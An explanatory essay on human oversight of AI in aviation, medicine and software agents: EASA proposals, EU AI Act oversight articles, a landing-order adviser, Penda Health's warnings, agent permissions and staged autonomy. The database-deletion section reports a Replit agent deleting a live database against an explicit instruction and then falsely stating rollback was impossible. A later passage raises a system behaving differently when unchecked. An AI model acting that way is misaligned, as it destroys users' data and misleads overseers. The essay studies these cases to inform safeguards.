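The 2024 guidance was not binding. EASA made its first formal proposal on November 10, 2025, and describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation.

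Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. By September, EASA had not yet responded to them and the second proposal had not appeared, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA (2026) also released a new draft of its guidance in June and took comments until August 12. The draft adds Level 3, which includes operations where the responsible person is elsewhere or where nobody is present. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

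In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) argues that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that regulators should ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The agency also suggests that an AI tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. That is sensible when an engineer repeats a calculation by another method, but it would be risky when a person only looks over the outputs, because people who see an AI's answer first tend to adopt its errors.

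Pilots' representatives want stricter limits. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association considers "black box" systems, whose decision-making nobody can follow, unsuitable for such uses. In breast screening, measurements partly replaced an explanation of how the software decides, because hospitals could count hundreds of cancers. An airliner may never face the same emergency twice, so aviation regulators have much less data to rely on.

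### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. Its provision on human oversight, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behavior;
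- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it with a button or similar means, so that it halts in a safe state.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police and border control. This two-person check is the article's clearest use of redundancy, though both people may make the same mistake if they see the system's match first.

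The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backups and fail-safe plans, but the article does not require them to. Neither article sets a time limit for noticing an error or a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch.

The provision on automation bias is weak for another reason. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts the duty mainly on the companies that provide AI and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Even a well-designed warning can fail if a hospital gives a doctor 30 seconds per case. Awareness of the bias also has limited effects, as the student experiments showed.

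These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the law's Annex III, such as hiring and biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Most high-risk systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

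The EU regulates aviation separately, but when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's requirements into account, including Articles 14 and 15. The 2026 amendment also narrows the definition of a safety function. A system has one if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it only improves performance, efficiency or convenience. An air traffic tool meant to reduce delays might therefore fall outside the definition, even if a bad recommendation could keep an aircraft low on fuel in the air.

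### An AI that recommends a landing order

In December 2023 a controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after its crew declared a fuel emergency. British investigators found that the controller was dealing with a complex situation and a high workload. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) base an invented example on this incident. In the example, an AI helps a controller fit an unexpected arrival into the landing order.

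In Larwood and colleagues' design, the controller sees the current order of aircraft and a recommended new one. The controller and the software each assess the traffic and work out where the extra aircraft should go. The controller then chooses which plan to follow. In EASA's terms this is Level 1B, since the software only recommends.

The first problem they describe is a recommendation that keeps changing. Suppose the software can put the emergency aircraft second or third, and both positions let it land with enough fuel. The software estimates that the other aircraft will be delayed by a total of 400 seconds under one plan and 395 under the other. Each new radar or wind reading shifts these estimates by about 10 seconds, so the two plans keep swapping places on the screen. The controller may have started carrying out one plan when the software recommends the other.

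Engineers can prevent this with hysteresis, which means that the software needs a stronger reason to change its output than to keep it. A light that turns green above 50% will flicker when the reading hovers around 50%. If it turns green only above 55% and red only below 45%, it stays steady. The landing software could similarly keep its first recommendation unless

delay under the current plan − delay under the new plan > 60 seconds

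or the current plan becomes unsafe. The price is that the controller sometimes works with a plan that is up to a minute worse than the best one. That is a small cost compared with having to reread the order every few seconds.

Another problem is a recommendation that the controller can't understand in time. Suppose the next aircraft has to start slowing down within 40 seconds to leave a gap. The software takes 10 seconds to find a plan, the controller takes 20 to understand it and 5 to compare it with their own, and instructing the pilot takes another 10. The total is 45 seconds, so the plan is already useless when it appears. Calculating faster would help a little. Showing only the changes, for example "Flight 12 lands before Flight 7, which loses two minutes", might save more, because understanding the plan takes the longest.

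Larwood and colleagues describe two ways a controller may react to repeatedly getting advice they can't understand. The controller may stop looking at it, which the researchers call disuse, or accept it anyway, which they call misuse. An airport that measured only how often controllers accept the advice would count misuse as a success. The researchers suggest watching for unusual patterns of acceptance, and a controller who accepts everything should attract as much attention as one who accepts nothing.

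The software may also be least reliable in an emergency, because its developers had few emergencies to train it on. It could warn the controller when traffic is outside the conditions it was built for, but Larwood and colleagues point out that this can be hard to detect.

### The same tool with steps and a way back

A stepwise version of the tool could work like this:

1. The controller marks the emergency. The existing order stays in force, and the new one appears beside it as a draft, with the time by which the controller has to use it.
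2. The controller accepts, edits or rejects the draft. Accepting it changes the plan on the screen but sends nothing to any aircraft.
3. The software lists the instructions in a safe order, starting with the one that opens the gap. The controller gives that instruction, the pilot reads it back, and the radar shows whether the aircraft is slowing down.
4. Once the gap is opening, the controller turns the emergency aircraft into it. If the gap doesn't open, the controller uses the next one.
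5. If the draft expires before the controller has started, the software withdraws it and calculates a new one from the aircraft's current positions.

Rejecting a draft in step 2 is a true undo. After step 3, the aircraft have already slowed down or turned, so an undo button that restored the old list on the screen would not restore the old situation, just as turning back did not at Cali. The software should instead offer a new plan that starts from the present situation.

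A separate check should monitor the distances between aircraft continuously, without using the sequencing software's predictions. Otherwise, a wrong estimate of an aircraft's speed could both produce a bad landing order and cause the check to classify that order as safe.

If the tool itself sent the instructions to the aircraft after the controller approved them, it would become a Level 2A system. The controller would save time on the radio, but would no longer say the instructions aloud in step 3, which can expose a mistake. Keeping the readback and the radar check would preserve some of that protection.

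### Tools already in use or on trial

Airports have used simpler sequencing software for decades. These programs, called arrival managers, calculate a landing order and show controllers how much time each aircraft should gain or lose. Since 2015, screens at London Heathrow have also shown controllers how far apart to keep arriving aircraft, based on time instead of a fixed distance. Aircraft take longer to cover a fixed distance in a strong headwind, so fewer can land each hour. Time-based spacing prevents some of that loss.

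EASA's 2024 guidance includes spacing tools of this type among its worked examples for machine learning, along with software that predicts how fast aircraft will climb and descend. Both support the controller's decisions without giving instructions to pilots. Project Bluebird, a British research project involving the air traffic company NATS, has gone further by testing AI agents that direct traffic in a simulated copy of real airspace. A bad instruction there endangers no aircraft, and the researchers can run the same traffic again.

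Developers are also building advisers for the cockpit. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition EASA held in September 2026. It helps a crew organize information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot still makes the decisions and can trace the software's reasoning. A demonstration at a conference can't show whether a crew under pressure would have time to trace that reasoning.

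### Graded warnings at Penda Health

Medicine has better evidence on when an adviser should interrupt. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Penda Health, the Kenyan company that owns the clinics, developed the AI tool, AI Consult, and studied it with OpenAI.

AI Consult ran in the background while a clinician filled in the patient's electronic record. At certain points it sent the notes to a language model, which returned one of three results. Green meant it had found no problem. Yellow marked a moderate concern, which the clinician could open or ignore. Red marked a possible danger to the patient, and the clinician had to read it before continuing. The clinician still made every decision, even after a red result.

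Only some clinicians had access to the tool. Independent doctors rated the records of a random sample of more than 5,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The researchers estimated that using the tool across Penda's clinics would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits and treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year.

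The warnings had little effect until the organization supported their use. At first, clinicians who saw the warnings left problems marked red about as often as those whose visits the tool checked without showing them the results. Penda then had colleagues promote the tool, coached individual clinicians and measured how they used it. The share of visits that ended with a red result fell to about 20% with the tool, compared with about 40% without it.

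Clinicians with access also triggered fewer red results on their first attempt as the study went on. They may have learned from the warnings, which would be the opposite of what the Polish colonoscopy study suggested. But they may also have learned to write notes that avoid red results, without improving the care itself. The raters, like the tool, judged the records, so they could not fully separate these explanations.

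Patients' own reports were less clear. About 3.8% of the group with AI said they did not feel better afterward, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Most patients at such clinics recover anyway, so a study needs many serious cases to detect a benefit. PATH, a global health nonprofit, set up a randomized trial with Penda to measure the effect on patients' health directly.

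### Permissions for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task on a computer by choosing and taking actions, such as editing files, running programs or sending messages. A task may involve hundreds of actions, but the user usually specifies only the result. Mirsky and colleagues note that users often don't make clear which decisions they want to keep for themselves. Someone who asks an assistant to organize a busy week may be happy for it to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting.

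The simplest remedy is to set permissions by type of action. The right setting depends mostly on how easily someone can undo the result:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Suitable permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Nothing to undo, unless the contents then leave the computer | Allow within chosen folders |
| Edit a file | Yes, from a saved copy | Allow, with a checkpoint |
| Delete a database | Only from a backup, without the changes made since | Ask, and require a recent backup |
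| Make a payment | Perhaps, if the bank or recipient cooperates | Ask, with a spending limit |
| Send or publish private information | No | Ask each time, showing the text and recipient |
| Start or change a medical treatment | No, though a doctor may be able to counteract it | Leave to a clinician |

The software that runs the agent has to enforce these permissions. An instruction such as "don't delete anything" is part of the model's input, and the model may fail to follow it. If the agent's account has no right to delete the database, the agent can't delete it even if the model misreads an instruction.

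A preview shows the effect of an action before it happens. For a file edit, this is usually a list of the lines that would change. For a deletion, the number of records that would be deleted is more informative than the command, since a command that deletes one customer's record can look almost the same as one that deletes them all.

A checkpoint is a saved state that the user can return to, and rollback means returning to it. Rollback restores only what the checkpoint recorded. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, saves files before it edits them with its own editing tool, but its checkpoints don't capture changes it makes by running commands. Users who rely on rollback need to know beforehand that it won't undo those changes.

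A delay can make some otherwise permanent actions reversible for a while. An email program can hold a message for ten minutes, and a storage service can keep deleted files for 30 days. The user gets more time to notice an error without having to approve anything in advance.

### How often users approve

Approval protects people only if they consider the request. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show whether they were careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the user refuses 70. Those refusals might include all 10 harmful requests or none of them. To find out whether users catch harmful requests, a company would have to insert test requests that a careful user should refuse but that do no harm if approved.

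Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code approve its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

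This can be a reasonable way to supervise an agent, because a person who watches the whole task may notice that it is going in the wrong direction even when each step looks harmless. But it replaces approval with a veto, so the user has to notice a bad action before it finishes, and a computer can delete a folder in less than a second.

A sandbox reduces the number of permission requests without relying on the user's speed. It is a closed-off area of the computer where the agent can work freely but can't reach other files or unapproved websites. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. The remaining requests are more likely to deserve attention.

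A second model can also review each action and block those it judges dangerous. Anthropic's version wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. This is better than approving every action but worse than having a user read every request carefully. The two models may also make the same errors.

Mirsky and colleagues add that passing a decision to a person is useless if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. When an agent has worked for an hour and then asks to run a long command, the person may no longer know what the command is for.

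### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

According to the agent's messages, a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. The recovery worked because the backup didn't depend on the agent. If he had relied on the agent's messages, he would have treated a reversible error as permanent.

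Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from live ones and announced a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Lemkin had given his order to stop only as a text instruction, whereas the separation limits what the agent can reach, so it works even when the agent ignores or misreads its instructions.

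This single incident became known because the user described it publicly, and it is weak evidence of how often agents do this. It resembles the A300 and MAX accidents in that the person had told the system what he wanted, but the system still had enough authority to do the opposite.

### Asking only when it matters

The study of agent autonomy also estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked for approval only before those actions would make 8 requests per 1,000 actions.

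A small share per action can still add up over a long task. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, the chance that a task of 100 actions contains at least one would be

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

The requests probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many tasks would contain none and others several. A user could realistically pay close attention to one or two requests in a task, but not to a hundred.

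This approach depends on recognizing which actions are irreversible, and the same kind of action can be reversible in one case but not in another. Changing a web page is easy to undo, but if the change published a customer's address, restoring the old page doesn't recall the copies people have already made. Reversible errors can also become permanent with time. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet is easy to correct until someone uses it to set a price or a dose. When the software can't determine whether an action is reversible, it should treat it as irreversible.

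### Widening authority as evidence accumulates

A company can start an AI at a low grade and raise the grade later. An assistant that answers customers' emails might first draft replies that nobody sends, so that staff can compare them with their own. It might then send replies after staff approve them, later send routine ones unless someone stops it, and finally send routine ones on its own while still asking staff about refunds and complaints.

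How long each stage should last depends on the error rate the company can accept. If an assistant has completed n actions without a harmful error, and its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for the error rate:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 clean replies, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At 2,000 replies a month, that would be up to six harmful replies. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 clean replies. Butler and Finelli described the same difficulty for flight software, but a busy company can sometimes collect the number of replies needed here.

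The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed every error. If reviewers catch only a share c of them, the limit becomes

p ≈ 3 / (c × n)

so with c at 60%, 1,000 clean replies show only that the rate is below 0.5%. A long record of approvals is weak evidence if the users approved without reading. A company can get better evidence by having someone examine a random sample closely, and by inserting known errors to measure c.

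Whether to stop reviewing also depends on how much the errors cost. Suppose the error rate is 0.5%, reviewers catch 60% of the errors, and a bad reply costs $50 on average. Reviewing then saves 0.005 × 0.6 × $50, or 15 cents per reply. If a review takes 15 seconds of an employee's time at $40 an hour, it costs about 17 cents, slightly more than it saves. At the same error and catch rates, reviewing a payment where an error costs $5,000 saves $15, so those reviews are clearly worth keeping. The company can therefore reasonably give the same agent different authority for different actions, even if it makes errors equally often.

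Good results also apply only to the conditions in which the company obtained them. Answers to a thousand routine questions are little evidence of how the assistant handles a threat of suicide or a legal demand. When the model is updated, the company has to gather at least some of the evidence again. EASA's 2024 guidance avoids part of this problem by covering only models that stay frozen after approval, but companies that rent a language model may find that its provider has replaced it. And a system might behave differently when nobody is checking, which would make the record from the supervised stage misleading.

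EASA sets a system's level by the most the system can do, so a manufacturer can't qualify a future virtual copilot as a mere adviser and switch on its other functions later. The copilot has to meet the requirements for the higher level before anyone uses those functions. Consumer software has no comparable rule, and a user can often widen an agent's authority by changing one setting.

Someone also has to be able to narrow the adviser's authority again. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct individual outputs from those who watch the system's performance over days or weeks and can retrain or redesign it. A person who sees one odd reply may have no reason to suspect a trend, so the decision to return to an earlier stage belongs mainly to the second group. They need a threshold set in advance, such as two harmful replies in a month, because people are tempted to explain away each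 error in a system that saves money.

Returning to an earlier stage requires reviewers as well as a change of setting. If the company has moved its reviewers to other work after a year of good results, the assistant's replies will wait for approval with nobody to read them. The company can keep the return possible by having a few employees answer some of the emails themselves to stay in practice, though this reduces the savings.
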